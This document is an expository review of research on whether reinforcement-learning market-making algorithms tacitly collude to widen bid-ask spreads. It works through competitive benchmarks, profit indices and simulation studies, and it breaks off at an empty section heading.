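# Do Learning Algorithms That Make Markets Tacitly Collude to Widen Spreads?

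## How market makers set spreads and what tacit collusion means

A market maker is a firm or program that continuously offers to buy and sell an asset. It buys at a price called the bid and sells at a higher price called the ask. The difference between the two is the spread. Someone who buys a share at the ask and immediately sells it back at the bid loses the spread, and the market maker earns it. Savers, companies and pension funds pay this charge when they trade, though it usually doesn't appear on any bill.

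Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, cite samples in which algorithms set the prices for about 42% of stock trades and 60% of currency trades. Until recently these programs followed rules that people wrote, but some newer ones learn how to set prices by trial and error. When researchers put several of these learning programs into a simulated market, spreads often settle wider than competition should allow, even though the programs never exchange messages. Human dealers have also been suspected of keeping spreads wide, as Nasdaq dealers were in the 1990s, when they rarely quoted in odd eighths of a dollar, but learning programs can produce wide spreads without anyone intending it. Judging such a result requires a benchmark for the competitive spread and a definition of collusion that means more than high prices.

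### What the spread pays for

Much of a spread covers the market maker's costs, including order handling (staff, technology, and exchange and clearing fees) and inventory risk. A market maker that has just bought a large block of shares must hold them until a buyer turns up, and the price may fall in the meantime. It therefore lowers both its bid and ask quotes to attract buyers and deter further sellers. *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets* (Cont and Xiong, 2023) gives every dealer in its model a running cost that grows with the square of the dealer's inventory. When five or ten dealers compete, a dealer at its inventory limit will trade at a small loss relative to the market price to shed the position.

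The remaining cost is adverse selection, the market maker's loss from trading with people who know more than it does about the asset's value. These informed traders buy when the ask is too low and sell when the bid is too high. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that the presence of informed traders alone produces a positive spread, even if the market maker is indifferent to risk and expects no profit. The market maker has to recover the loss from everyone else. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an early statement of this principle: for a market maker to survive, the gains from people who trade because they need cash "must exceed his losses to information motivated transactors".

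The relative size of each cost depends on the market. Huang and Stoll (1997), in *The Components of the Bid-Ask Spread*, found a large order-processing component and smaller, though significant, components for adverse selection and inventory. *Decomposing the bid-ask spread in multi-dealer markets* applied a modified version of their method to foreign-exchange dealers and found that adverse selection was the largest component and the other two were small. Neither study estimates market power separately, which is hard to do. When Glosten and Harris (1988), in *Estimating the Components of the Bid/Ask Spread*, decomposed spreads on the New York Stock Exchange, one part captured asymmetric information and the other combined the market maker's monopoly power with inventory and clearing costs. A modest markup can go unnoticed in that second part. Simulations are appealing largely because the researcher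 sets the costs and so knows the competitive spread exactly.

This literature often uses two measures of the spread. The quoted half-spread is the distance between the ask (or bid) and the asset's expected value before the trade. The realised half-spread is what the market maker earns per trade, measured once the asset's value is known. In the basic models, it averages zero under full competition.

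### Order books and requests for quote

Market makers work in two main settings. On an exchange with a limit order book, they post standing offers on a public list, and each incoming order trades with the best-priced offer, or the earliest one if prices are equal. Most corporate bonds, swaps and currencies trade differently. In those markets, a customer may send an electronic request for quote to several dealers at once, and the best response wins, as in a small sealed-bid auction (Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*). Customers often ask only a few of the dealers in the market, which can weaken competition.

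Colliard and colleagues simulate request-for-quote markets, as do Cont and Xiong. This matters for collusion because a dealer who loses a request for quote may learn only that it lost, whereas a rival on an order book can see an undercut almost at once and respond. *Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?* (2022) notes that punishment for undercutting becomes obscure when market makers cannot observe their competitors' actions, especially when there are many competitors.

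### The competitive price, worked through

A small version of the Glosten-Milgrom model, with numbers from *Q-Learning and Algorithmic Market Making* (Guarino, Jehiel and Symons-Hicks, 2025), shows where a competitive spread comes from. An asset is worth either 98 or 102, with equal probability. Of the traders who arrive, 30% know its value, and the other 70% buy or sell at random, whatever the price. The market maker knows these proportions but cannot tell which traders are informed, and it has no handling or inventory costs.

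Suppose a trader buys. If the asset is worth 102, all the informed traders buy (30% of arrivals) and so do half of the rest (35%), which makes 65%. If it is worth 98, the informed traders sell, and only the 35% buy. Since the two values were equally likely to begin with, a purchase raises the probability of the high value from 0.5 to 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.35) = 0.65. The asset's expected value, given that somebody has just bought it, is therefore

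0.65 × 102 + 0.35 × 98 = 100.6.

At an ask of 100.6, the market maker's expected profit is zero. Out of every hundred arrivals, on average fifteen are informed buyers, who each take 1.40 from the market maker, for a total of 21. Another thirty-five are uninformed buyers, who each overpay by 0.60, for a total of 21, which offsets the loss. The same reasoning for a sale gives a bid of 99.4.

The quoted half-spread here is 0.6 and the realised half-spread averages zero. The market maker is quoting the competitive price, or Glosten-Milgrom price, at which it expects zero profit given that a trade occurs. In this symmetric case the half-spread is the informed share times the distance from the average value to either extreme, 0.3 × 2. If the asset were worth 96 or 104, the half-spread would double to 1.2 with no change in how hard market makers compete. Onger and Foscari (2026), in *Equilibria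 and Learning in Competitive Market Making*, prove a similar result in a different model, where for broad families of value distributions the competitive spread is proportional to the standard deviation of the asset's value. A test that uses only prices can misclassify this widening as collusion.

For simplicity, the example assumes that uninformed traders accept any price. When customers can refuse to trade, the ask affects who buys, which in turn affects what the ask should be. The competitive ask must then equal the asset's expected value given a purchase *at that ask*, an equation that usually requires a computer to solve.

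### Why two market makers should be enough

The standard explanation for why market makers accept zero profit is that even two of them will undercut each other until almost no profit is left, an argument that goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Joseph Bertrand. In the same example with two market makers, both ask 101.60. Half of all arrivals buy, and each purchase brings in 1.00 more than the asset is worth on average, so the pair earns 0.50 per arrival and each gets 0.25. If one lowers its ask to 101.55, it wins every buyer and earns 0.475, nearly double. The other now earns nothing from buyers and has the same reason to go to 101.50. Each cut raises the profit of whoever makes it until the ask is close to 100.60, below which sales lose money on average.

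Undercutting stops at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no participant can gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. The tick size, the smallest permitted price step, can create more than one equilibrium. If both market makers ask 100.65 and the tick is 0.05, a market maker that undercuts must ask 100.60 and earns nothing, so 100.65 is an equilibrium too. Colliard and colleagues account for this by comparing their algorithms with the least competitive equilibrium on the price grid.

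This result depends on the best price winning the whole trade. In Cont and Xiong's model, a dealer's chance of winning falls smoothly as its quote gets worse, so undercutting is less rewarding. In equilibrium, two dealers quote tighter spreads than a monopolist would, and five generally quote tighter spreads than two, but the equilibrium spread need not be the one that gives zero profit. "Above the competitive level" therefore refers to different levels in different papers. Quoting both a bid and an ask can also prevent some zero-profit quotes from being equilibria. In the market that Onger and Foscari study, a trader buys if the asset's value is above the midpoint of the best quotes and sells if it is below. A market maker can cut its ask and also lower its bid, which lowers the midpoint and brings in more buyers. Even so, in every equilibrium where the market makers do not randomise, they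 make zero expected profit on each side.

### Joint profit and the profit index

The joint-profit benchmark, the opposite extreme from competition, is the set of quotes that market makers would choose if they maximised their combined profit. Cont and Xiong compute it by solving the problem of a central planner who sees every dealer's inventory and sets everyone's quotes. The example with values of 98 and 102 has no sensible joint-profit benchmark because its uninformed traders would pay any price, so a cartel could charge without limit.

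In the game studied by Colliard and colleagues, the asset is worth 0 or 4 with equal chance. Each client adds a private valuation to that value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 5, and buys only if the best ask is no higher than the total. The competitive ask is 2.68. Two dealers acting as one would maximize their profit by asking about 6.5, and would together earn about 0.70 per client. With a higher ask, they would lose more from missed sales than they gained on the remaining ones.

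To place an outcome between the two benchmarks, researchers commonly use a measure from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, the best-known study of learning algorithms that set prices for ordinary goods:

profit index = (average profit − Nash profit) / (joint-profit level − Nash profit).

An index of zero means the competitive outcome, and an index of one means the perfect cartel outcome. If both dealers in the game above asked 5, they would earn about 0.61 between them. With a Nash profit of zero, the index would be roughly 0.87, even though an ask of 5 is only three-fifths of the way from 2.68 to 6.5. Profit changes little near its peak, so the index can be high even when prices are well below a cartel's. Low values also need care, because Calvano and colleagues note that in their baseline, rounding the Nash price up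 to the next price on the grid already puts the index near 0.12.

### Three things a high price can be

Market makers collude explicitly when they communicate to agree on their quotes, and tacitly when they keep prices up without communicating, because each expects that undercutting the others would reduce its later profit. A price is supracompetitive if it is above the competitive equilibrium, whatever the cause.

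The undercutting argument above treats each trader's arrival as a separate contest, but tacit collusion becomes possible when one contest affects the next. In the earlier example, two market makers ask 101.60 and earn 0.25 each per arrival. Undercutting earns one of them 0.475 once, but if the rival then drops to the competitive price for good, the undercutter earns nothing afterwards. If each market maker values profit from the next arrival at δ times profit from the present one, holding the price is worth 0.25 / (1 − δ), which is at least 0.475 whenever δ is about 0.47 or more. A moderately patient market maker therefore keeps the high price. This reasoning requires that the rival notices the cut and reacts to it, and that the first market maker foresees the reaction or has learned to act as though it did. If any of these conditions fails, the high price can persist only by mistake.

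For this reason, Calvano and colleagues do not treat high prices as proof of collusion. Following the economist Joseph Harrington, they write that collusion in the economic sense involves "a reward-punishment scheme", and that without one a high price may just be a failure to optimise. They point to an earlier simulation by the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which algorithms held back output, and so raised prices, even more when they had no memory of past actions and could not have punished anyone. Cont and Xiong use the term "tacit collusion" more loosely, giving it what they call an operational definition that refers only to price outcomes. Two groups can therefore agree on a simulation's results and still disagree about whether it shows collusion. The stricter sense is more useful here because it separates coordination from error, and the two call for different remedies.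 It also lies roughly at the limit of competition law, since antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements.

### How a Q-learning program picks its quotes

Most of the evidence comes from programs that use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running profit estimate for each action and mostly plays the best one. The estimate is the action's Q-value. Guarino and colleagues give each of their market makers 71 possible asks, from 99.50 to 103.00 in steps of 0.05, and 71 possible bids. When a trader arrives, the program usually quotes the ask and bid with the highest Q-values. It then observes its profit and revises the entries for the two prices it quoted, each on the profit from its own side:

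new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × profit just earned.

All other entries stay the same. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. Suppose it is 0.1 and the estimate for an ask of 101 is 0.30. If the program sells at 101 and the asset turns out to be worth 102, it loses 1.00 and the estimate falls to 0.17. If the asset turns out to be worth 98, it gains 3.00 and the estimate rises to 0.57. One trade can move the estimate a long way, and the program can distinguish luck from a good price only by trying again. At a learning rate of 0.1, a result loses half its weight after about seven further tries at the same price. At 0.01, the rate that Colliard and colleagues use, this takes about seventy tries, so the estimates are steadier but slower to change.

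A program that always quoted the price with the highest current estimate would never find out whether another price was better, so programs explore by sometimes quoting a price at random. Exploration costs money because most random prices are bad, and it seems to be worth less as the estimates improve, so programmers usually reduce it over time. In a common version, the chance of a random quote at step t is e^(−βt), where β sets how fast the chance falls. Colliard and colleagues choose β = 0.00008 and run each market for a million clients. By the 50,000th client, the chance of a random quote is about 2%. Over the whole run, a program makes around 12,500 random quotes, or about 90 for each of its 139 prices. Once random quotes have died out, a price that the program has stopped quoting keeps its last estimate, right or wrong.

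Whether a program can punish depends on what it remembers. The rule above has no memory of what rivals did, and a program that follows it cannot make its next quote depend on whether somebody has just undercut. Calvano and colleagues use a fuller rule that keeps a separate set of estimates for each situation, or state:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q-value in the next state].

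Here a is the price and s is the state, which in their baseline consists of the prices both firms charged in the previous period. With two firms and 15 possible prices, there are 225 states and 3,375 entries to learn. The last term counts future profit, discounted by δ, so the program can in principle learn that cutting its price now leads to a less profitable state next period, but it isn't guaranteed to. Q-learning provably finds the best policy for a single learner in a stable environment, under certain conditions on exploration and learning rates. When several programs learn at once, they keep changing the environment for each other, and no general proof covers that case.

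Actor-critic methods replace the table with two neural networks. The actor takes the market maker's situation as input and outputs a pair of quotes, and the critic estimates how much profit those quotes will bring. Cont and Xiong use such a method, which lets their dealers choose from a continuous range of prices and quote differently at each level of inventory.

In simulations with both kinds of program, spreads have come out above the competitive level, and researchers give three incompatible explanations. Cont and Xiong argue that market makers who learn only from their own trades can arrive at tacit collusion, with spreads strictly above the Nash equilibrium. Colliard and colleagues argue that their algorithms cannot collude because they have no memory and so cannot punish a rival. In their account, the algorithms quote wide spreads because profits are too noisy and exploration too brief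 for them to learn that undercutting is profitable. Guarino and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on the algorithm's design, and that an algorithm able to work out what it would have earned at other prices learns to quote competitively.

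## The view that learning market makers coordinate

The case for coordination begins outside finance. Earlier work had shown that learning programs can arrive at high prices. Calvano and colleagues, who simulated competing firms, also examined the strategies behind the prices. They found programs that, without being instructed to, cut their prices after a rival undercut them and later raised their prices again. Trial and error might produce the same behaviour among dealers, who change their prices far more often than sellers of ordinary goods and so give their programs more to learn from.

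### Pricing programs that learned to punish

In the baseline game, two firms sell similar products at a unit cost of 1. Each firm uses a Q-learning program with a one-period memory to set its price. The firms set prices simultaneously in each period, and customers buy from one firm, the other, or neither. A firm that charges slightly more than its rival loses only some of its customers. The Nash price would be about 1.47 if the firms met only once, and the price under perfect collusion would be about 1.9.

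Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. Nearly all sessions settled, meaning that neither program's strategy changed for 100,000 periods. The average profit index was between 0.7 and 0.9 across these combinations, and about 0.85 in the setting they studied most closely.

High profits could still come from a failure to optimise, so they checked how good the strategies were. In about half the sessions in that setting, each program's strategy was the best possible reply to the other's, and on average a program missed out on only about 0.2% of its possible payoff. They also removed the conditions for collusion. Programs without memory, which cannot punish, earned only slightly more than the rounding of prices to a grid would explain. When programs gave little weight to the future (a δ of 0.35), the index fell to 0.16, while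 rounding alone can produce 0.12. The programs therefore learned to compete, more or less, when the conditions for collusion were missing, which makes it hard to attribute their high prices to a general inability to learn.

The central evidence is a deviation test, which forces one trained algorithm to undercut and records how its rivals respond. Once a pair of algorithms had settled, Calvano and colleagues overrode one algorithm's price for a single period, setting it to the price that would earn the most against the rival's current price. The rival kept following its learned strategy, and the algorithm that had undercut returned to its own learned strategy in the next period.

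The rival cut its price in the next period. Both prices then climbed back gradually, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that undercut earned less discounted profit than if it had left its price alone, and the average loss was 3–4%. In sessions where both firms had been charging 1.78, the rival responded to a cut of any size by dropping its price 13%, to about 1.54, which was still above the Nash price.

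After a small forced price cut, both programs went below the reduced price before climbing back. This counts against the objection that they were not punishing the cut but simply returning to their resting point, as any stable system does after a push. Such a system would not be expected to drop further first. Across the grid of settings, harsher price cuts by the rival also went with higher profits (a correlation of 0.76), as one would expect if the threat of punishment was holding prices up.

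The punishments were milder than the one in the earlier worked example, where a single undercut brings competitive prices permanently. Calvano and colleagues never saw their programs learn that strategy, and they give a plausible reason. A program that is exploring will sooner or later undercut by accident, and permanent punishment would then keep both programs at low prices, so only strategies that return to higher prices after a punishment can survive the learning process.

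These results held up under many changes. The index was still above 0.77 when the two products were perfect substitutes, which is the relevant case for dealers because a share is the same whichever dealer sells it. It was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Random swings in demand lowered it to between 0.7 and 0.8, depending on their size. The most disruptive change was having a firm enter and leave the market at random, which lowered the index below 0.6, weakened punishments, and made undercutting profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases.

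It is less clear how much of this carries over to market making. Learning took 850,000 periods on average in the middle of the grid. Calvano and colleagues note that this many periods would take years in a market where each lasts a few minutes, but that financial markets could fit millions of interactions into days or even hours. The coordination was also specific to each pair. When they matched trained programs with new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A firm that trains its program in-house and then deploys it in a market of unfamiliar programs would therefore not start out colluding, though its program might learn to collude fairly quickly.

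The authors warn that their analysis does not apply to financial markets as it stands, because supply and demand work differently there and market power is usually more limited. The information available also differs. In the baseline game, each program sees exactly what its rival charged, and the same pair of prices always yields the same profit. A dealer answering a request for quote may not see the rival's price, and its profit may vary even when both prices stay the same.

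### Dealers that see only their own inventory

Cont and Xiong test whether the result holds in a dealer market. Clients request quotes from two identical dealers, and each dealer responds with an ask above and a bid below a market price that everyone knows. Clients arrive at a constant rate regardless of future price moves, so the model has no adverse selection. The dealers' costs come from inventory, and each dealer can hold at most five units long or short. Quotes are in basis points, or hundredths of a percent.

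Each dealer has its own actor and critic networks. In the original method, the critics use every participant's situation and actions during training. Cont and Xiong dropped that feature from their adaptation because it would require some communication between the dealers. In their version, a dealer learns only from its own inventory, quotes, trades and profits. The dealers affect each other only through their quotes, which change each other's chance of winning a request.

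Training lasts 500 episodes of 500 requests each, so a dealer learns from 250,000 requests. Each episode starts from random inventories. At every step, the networks adjust to a random batch of 32 past experiences. At the start of an episode, a dealer has a 5% chance of adding random noise to its quotes, and this chance declines during the episode. Cont and Xiong repeated the procedure 100 times and averaged the results.

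The trained dealers had clearly learned something about market making. A dealer with a long position lowered its ask to attract buyers, and positions stayed closer to zero in the second half of training than in the first. But the dealers' average quotes were wider than the Nash quotes at every inventory level, and wider than the joint-profit benchmark at most levels. Cont and Xiong then let the trained dealers trade with each other for 1,000 further steps from each of the 121 possible pairs of starting inventories, and the average spread again exceeded the Nash spread. Dealers that started with zero inventory also earned more than they would have with Nash strategies. With more dealers, quotes were narrower but still mostly wider than the Nash quotes.

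This is the most direct evidence about spreads for the coordination view. The programs had no instruction to collude and no channel for doing so. The gap appears in an average over 100 independent runs, so it is unlikely to be an accident of a single run.

### Did the dealers coordinate?

The first problem with this view is that the trained dealers cannot punish a rival for undercutting. An actor network's only input is its dealer's inventory. If a rival undercuts and wins the request, the losing dealer's inventory doesn't change, so it offers the next client the same quotes. A deviation test on these dealers therefore could not find the kind of response that Calvano and colleagues found. A slower reaction is possible while training continues, because a dealer that keeps losing requests collects different data and its quotes may shift. But the critic estimates a quote's value only from the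 profit it brings and the inventory it leads to, and has no input that would let it connect an undercut now with a rival's tighter quotes later.

The networks also began with quotes wider than the competitive level, because Cont and Xiong trained each actor to reproduce a monopolist's quotes before the dealers competed. They argue that this helps the learning converge and is realistic, since a real dealer would have some prior idea of how clients respond to prices. But the dealers then explored little, and did so by adding noise to their current quotes rather than drawing new ones from the whole range, so they might never have reached the competitive level.

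Cont and Xiong have a partial answer to this. Doubling the training to 1,000 episodes left the quotes at about the same level, so the dealers weren't still moving slowly towards Nash when training stopped. But quotes can stop moving either because a dealer has found the best response or because it has stopped learning anything useful, and longer training does not show which is the case. Starting the networks at or below the Nash quotes would be a better test. If the quotes then rose to the same level, the starting point could not be the explanation.

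Quotes above the joint-profit benchmark are also hard to explain as coordination. Combined profit is highest at the benchmark, so market makers that coordinate successfully should not quote above it, and quotes that high look more like a mistake.

However, Cont and Xiong compute their benchmarks, the Nash and joint-profit quotes, for a slightly different market from the one in which the dealers learned. In the benchmark market, some requests end without a trade, and wider quotes make this more common. In training, Cont and Xiong rescale the dealers' chances of winning so that every request ends in a trade with a dealer.

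Suppose that two dealers each win 20 of every 100 requests and the other 60 lead to no trade. One dealer then widens its quote and wins 15, a quarter fewer, while its rival wins 21. After rescaling, the first dealer's share falls from 50% to 15/36, or about 42%, a loss of only a sixth. Widening therefore loses a dealer less business in the training market, so even dealers who compete as hard as they can should quote wider there than the Nash benchmark. If both widen together, they lose no business, so a cartel in that market would widen to five basis points, the largest quote the networks can produce.

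This weakens the comparison with both benchmarks. Quotes above the Nash benchmark may partly reflect ordinary competition in a market where clients never leave, and quotes above the joint-profit benchmark need not be a mistake. The joint-profit benchmark is also only approximate. The exact calculation takes too long, so Cont and Xiong restrict the cartel to quotes that vary linearly with the dealers' inventories. Their experiment shows that independent learners can end up quoting well above a standard competitive benchmark, but it doesn't establish the cause.

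A defender of the coordination view can accept all this and reply that clients pay the wider spread whatever the cause. On a trade of $10 million, each extra basis point costs the client $1,000, whether the dealers have learned to avoid a price war or have failed to find a better quote. The defender is using an operational definition, which identifies coordination by its observable results, and this is persuasive for a regulator who can see prices but not the programs that set them.

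The cause affects how long the harm is likely to last. Calvano and colleagues point out that firms would probably soon discard algorithms that grossly fail to optimise, so these would hardly become an antitrust concern. A dealer whose program misses profitable undercuts has a strong incentive to fix it, and the fix benefits clients. But if rivals punish undercutting, a better program would keep the spread wide because that is more profitable.

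Definitions based on outcomes can also stretch "collusion" to cover something other than spreads. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) studies one market maker and one market taker, such as a hedge fund or a pension fund. The market maker decides how strongly trades move the price, and the taker decides how much to trade. Both measure success by the market value of what they hold, so if together they own some of the asset, a higher price makes both richer on paper. The paper proves that a broad class of simple learning rules leads the pair to keep the price persistently above the asset's fundamental value, which is how it defines collusion. If the two own none of the asset between them, this shared interest disappears. Because the model has only one market maker, with no rival to undercut it, the result has little bearing on whether competing market makers keep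 their spreads wide. The simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji also have little bearing on that question, because their colluding algorithms are speculators, but they are more relevant to punishment.

### When undercutting does not pay

Wide spreads can sometimes persist without punishment. *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (Han, 2021) studies market makers that choose from a short list of half-spreads. In the simplest version, two market makers quote on one side of the market and one order arrives in each period. The narrower quote wins the order, and equal quotes split it. The table gives a market maker's profit per period in two versions of this game. The wide half-spread is 0.8 in both, and the narrow one is either 0.1 or 0.41.

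| Quotes | Narrow = 0.1 (stag hunt) | Narrow = 0.41 (prisoner's dilemma) |
|---|---|---|
| Both wide | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Own narrow, rival's wide | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Both narrow | 0.05 | 0.205 |
| Own wide, rival's narrow | 0 | 0 |

In the first version, undercutting reduces a market maker's profit even on the next order. Narrowing from 0.8 to 0.1 wins the whole order but earns 0.10 instead of 0.40. Two wide quotes are therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so are two narrow quotes, because a market maker that widens alone gets no business. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while each can catch a hare alone.

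Programs that learn by experimenting tend to find the wide equilibrium. Against a rival that quotes at random, the wide quote earns 0.20 on average and the narrow one 0.075. The narrow quote earns more only if the rival also uses it more than about 86% of the time. Both programs therefore learn from early random play that the wide quote of 0.8 is profitable, and the more often each one uses it, the more profitable it becomes for the other.

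Han's programs use Q-learning without memory. They pick each quote with a probability that rises with its estimated profit, rather than exploring at a fixed or declining rate, and a setting called the temperature determines how random their choices are. When all estimates started at zero, the averages over ten runs implied that the programs would quote 0.8 about 94% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, and practically always at 0.01. But when Han gave the narrow quote a slightly higher starting estimate and made the learning rate fall faster, the programs settled on 0.1.

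Han calls this "cooperation" rather than "collusion" because programs without memory cannot punish. The distinction is fair. The market makers do coordinate, in that they reach the equilibrium that is better for them of the two, but no threat of retaliation keeps either from undercutting the other. Clients pay eight times the spread they would pay in the other equilibrium, but under the stricter definition this is not tacit collusion.

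Han also tested programs that remember the previous quotes, in a game with four half-spreads on each side and a cost for changes in inventory. Programs that ignored future profit nearly always chose the narrowest quotes, with or without memory, and earned about 0.100 per period. Among programs that gave future profit a weight of 0.9, those with memory earned 0.112 and those without earned 0.093. The higher profit with memory fits the coordination view, since far-sighted programs with memory are the ones that could learn to punish undercutting. However, Han did not force any of them to undercut, so the experiment leaves open whether they had learned to punish it. The far-sighted programs without memory also moved to wider quotes but earned less than the short-sighted ones, so their wide quotes look like poor learning rather than coordination.

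The stag hunt depends on a gap in the list of prices. An undercutter gets the whole order instead of half of it, so undercutting raises profit whenever the next narrower quote is more than half the current one. In a market with a small tick size, a market maker facing a rival at 0.8 could quote 0.79 and nearly double its profit. The payoffs also assume that clients trade at any spread. Han's reasons why this kind of cooperation may not have appeared in real markets include price-sensitive investors and the likelihood that firms use different algorithms.

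When the market makers have more quotes to choose from, Han's results depend heavily on the temperature. In one game with ten half-spreads from 0.1 to 1.0, the only Nash equilibrium is for both market makers to quote 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, the most common quote was 0.3, with a probability of about 17%, compared with about 9% for the equilibrium quote. Purely random choice would give each quote 10%, so much of this widening is leftover randomness. A program that never stops experimenting will sometimes quote wide spreads, so those quotes are little evidence of coordination.

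The gap disappears in the second column of the table, where the narrow half-spread is 0.41. Undercutting then earns 0.41 instead of 0.40, and the narrow quote is better whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With initial profit estimates of zero and a temperature of 0.01, eight of Han's ten runs ended with the narrow quote, as theory predicts. When Han raised the initial estimate for the wide quote by only 0.02, eight of ten runs ended with the wide quote, although each market maker could have earned more by undercutting.

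The settings largely explain this. At that temperature, the head start gives each program an 88% chance of opening with 0.8, so both do so about 78% of the time. Han's learning rate starts at 1, so the first profit replaces the old estimate entirely. After one shared order, each program's estimate is 0.40 for the wide quote and zero for the narrow one, which it has not yet tried. With that gap, its chance of trying the narrow quote in any given period is less than one in 10¹⁷. Both programs keep quoting 0.8 for as long as the simulation runs, and neither learns that 0.41 earns slightly more.

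## The view that wide spreads come from incomplete learning

The two programs in Han's prisoner's dilemma kept quoting 0.8 because neither went on to try 0.41, which would have earned slightly more. Colliard and colleagues argue that a similar failure can keep spreads wide even when programs try every price many times, because profits are too noisy for the programs to learn reliably that undercutting pays.

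### A market where punishment is impossible

Their simulation uses the request-for-quote game introduced earlier, in which the asset is worth 0 or 4 and the competitive ask is 2.68. Two Q-learning programs each quote one of 139 asks, from 1.1 to 14.9, to a million clients in a row. If a client buys, the program with the lower ask gets the sale, and the programs split it if their asks are equal. Each program starts with only the list of permitted prices and then receives only its own profits as feedback. It isn't told how clients value the asset, or even that it has a competitor. Because chance affects what the programs learn, Colliard and colleagues ran the market 1,000 times and compared the asks at the end of each run.

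The programs have no memory, so they cannot learn to punish a rival as the programs in Calvano and colleagues' study did. Colliard and colleagues point out that making the programs value future profit would not change this, because they would still have no past prices to respond to. They would also learn more slowly and settle on a higher ask.

In each of the 1,000 runs, the two programs ended up preferring the same ask, and it was always above the competitive one. This ask averaged 4.97, and its most common value was 4.60. Since the asset is worth 2 on average, the average quoted half-spread was about 2.97, compared with 0.68 under competition. The price grid explains very little of this gap, because the least competitive equilibrium on the grid has an ask of 2.8.

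The programs learned part of the task. At an ask of 4.97, a dealer loses about 0.90 per sale to adverse selection and keeps the other 2.07 as profit. Two dealers who both asked 4.97 would have a profit index of about 0.86, almost the same as the 0.85 that Calvano and colleagues found among programs that could punish. A high index is therefore no evidence of punishment. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Securities Markets*, told the French financial markets regulator that their algorithms "do not learn to collude but fail to learn to be competitive".

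### Why programs miss a profitable undercut

Suppose both programs ask 5.0. Each can expect to earn 0.30 per client. If one of them cuts its ask to 4.9, it wins every sale and can expect 0.59, nearly double. But a program never sees these averages. It sees the outcome of one client at a time, and at an ask of 4.9 there are three possible outcomes:

- About 70% of clients don't buy, and the program earns nothing.
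- About 21% buy when the asset is worth 4, and the program earns 0.90.
- About 8% buy when the asset is worth 0, and the program earns 4.90.

Two-thirds of the expected profit comes from the 8% of clients in the last group. More than a third of the time, a dozen tries in a row will include none of them, so undercutting will look worse than it is.

The variance of the undercutter's profit is about 1.8, so the standard deviation is about 1.3. The average of *n* tries has a standard error of 1.3 divided by the square root of *n*. The program needs about 85 tries at 4.9 for the gain of 0.29 to exceed two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck.

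Random exploration gives each price about 90 tries, which seems just enough, but half of them come before the 8,700th client, while the rival is still quoting many different prices. Profits earned then are a poor guide to what 4.9 would earn against 5.0. In the simulations, the average preferred ask fell for roughly the first 20,000 clients and then levelled off. After that, a program randomly tries any given price only about 18 more times on average.

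Eighteen tries do little to correct a bad estimate. Suppose early bad luck has left a program's estimate for 4.9 at 0.10. With a learning rate of 0.01, eighteen further tries that earn the true average of 0.59 would raise the estimate only to about 0.18. The program would still rank 5.0 higher, with a correct estimate of 0.30.

The problem gets worse as prices fall. The table repeats the calculation for other asks, using the simulation's parameters. The last column shows how many tries it takes for the gain to exceed two standard errors, assuming the program's earnings from matching its rival are already known.

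| Both ask | Profit from matching | Profit from undercutting by 0.1 | Gain | Variance of undercutter's profit | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 2.5 | 81 |
| 5.0 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 1.8 | 85 |
| 4.0 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 1.5 | 171 |
| 3.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 1.5 | 456 |
| 3.0 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.5 | about 11,000 |

At lower asks, undercutting the rival gains less profit, but the noise hardly shrinks. This explains why prices in the simulations fall at first and then stall well above the competitive level.

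A program that overrates a price will quote it, earn less than expected and correct the error, but if it underrates a price, it stops quoting it and the error stays. Asks above the rival's are easy to rule out because they always earn exactly zero. Matching the rival's ask is also fairly easy to evaluate because splitting each sale in half cuts the variance to a quarter. Undercutting gives the noisiest results, so the programs tend to end up tied at a high price.

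### The rival is also learning

The comparison of 85 tries with 90 is only a rough guide, partly because it leaves out the tries that result from the programs' starting estimates. Colliard and colleagues draw these at random between 3 and 6, but even a monopolist could expect only about 0.70 per client. A program's estimate for a price therefore falls as it tries that price, and it moves on to prices with higher estimates. This leads it to try each price many more times than it would through random exploration alone.

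A program that asks 5.0 would also earn more at any of the fourteen asks from 3.6 to 4.9 than it does by matching, so it doesn't need to discover 4.9 in particular. It stays at 5.0 only if it underrates all fourteen, and bad luck with clients would seldom cause that.

The rival's own learning offers a better explanation. While the rival is asking 3.5, any higher ask earns nothing, so the program lowers its profit estimate for every higher price it tries. If both programs later happen to ask 5.0 at the same time, each starts earning 0.30 per client. That may exceed both programs' estimates for every other price, in which case both keep asking 5.0.

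Colliard and colleagues tested the rival's influence by fixing one dealer's ask at 5.0 for the whole run. The other dealer's program faced the same erratic clients and kept the same learning rate and exploration schedule, but this time it learned to undercut. Its average preferred ask reached 4.9, the best reply to 5.0, after 46,043 clients, and 4.9 was also the most common choice at the end.

They conclude that a changing rival slows learning. The result arguably supports a stronger conclusion, since noise from clients alone did not prevent undercutting when the rival did not change. Incomplete learning at prices around 5.0 seems to require both a noisy market and another learner.

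### How noise changes the spread

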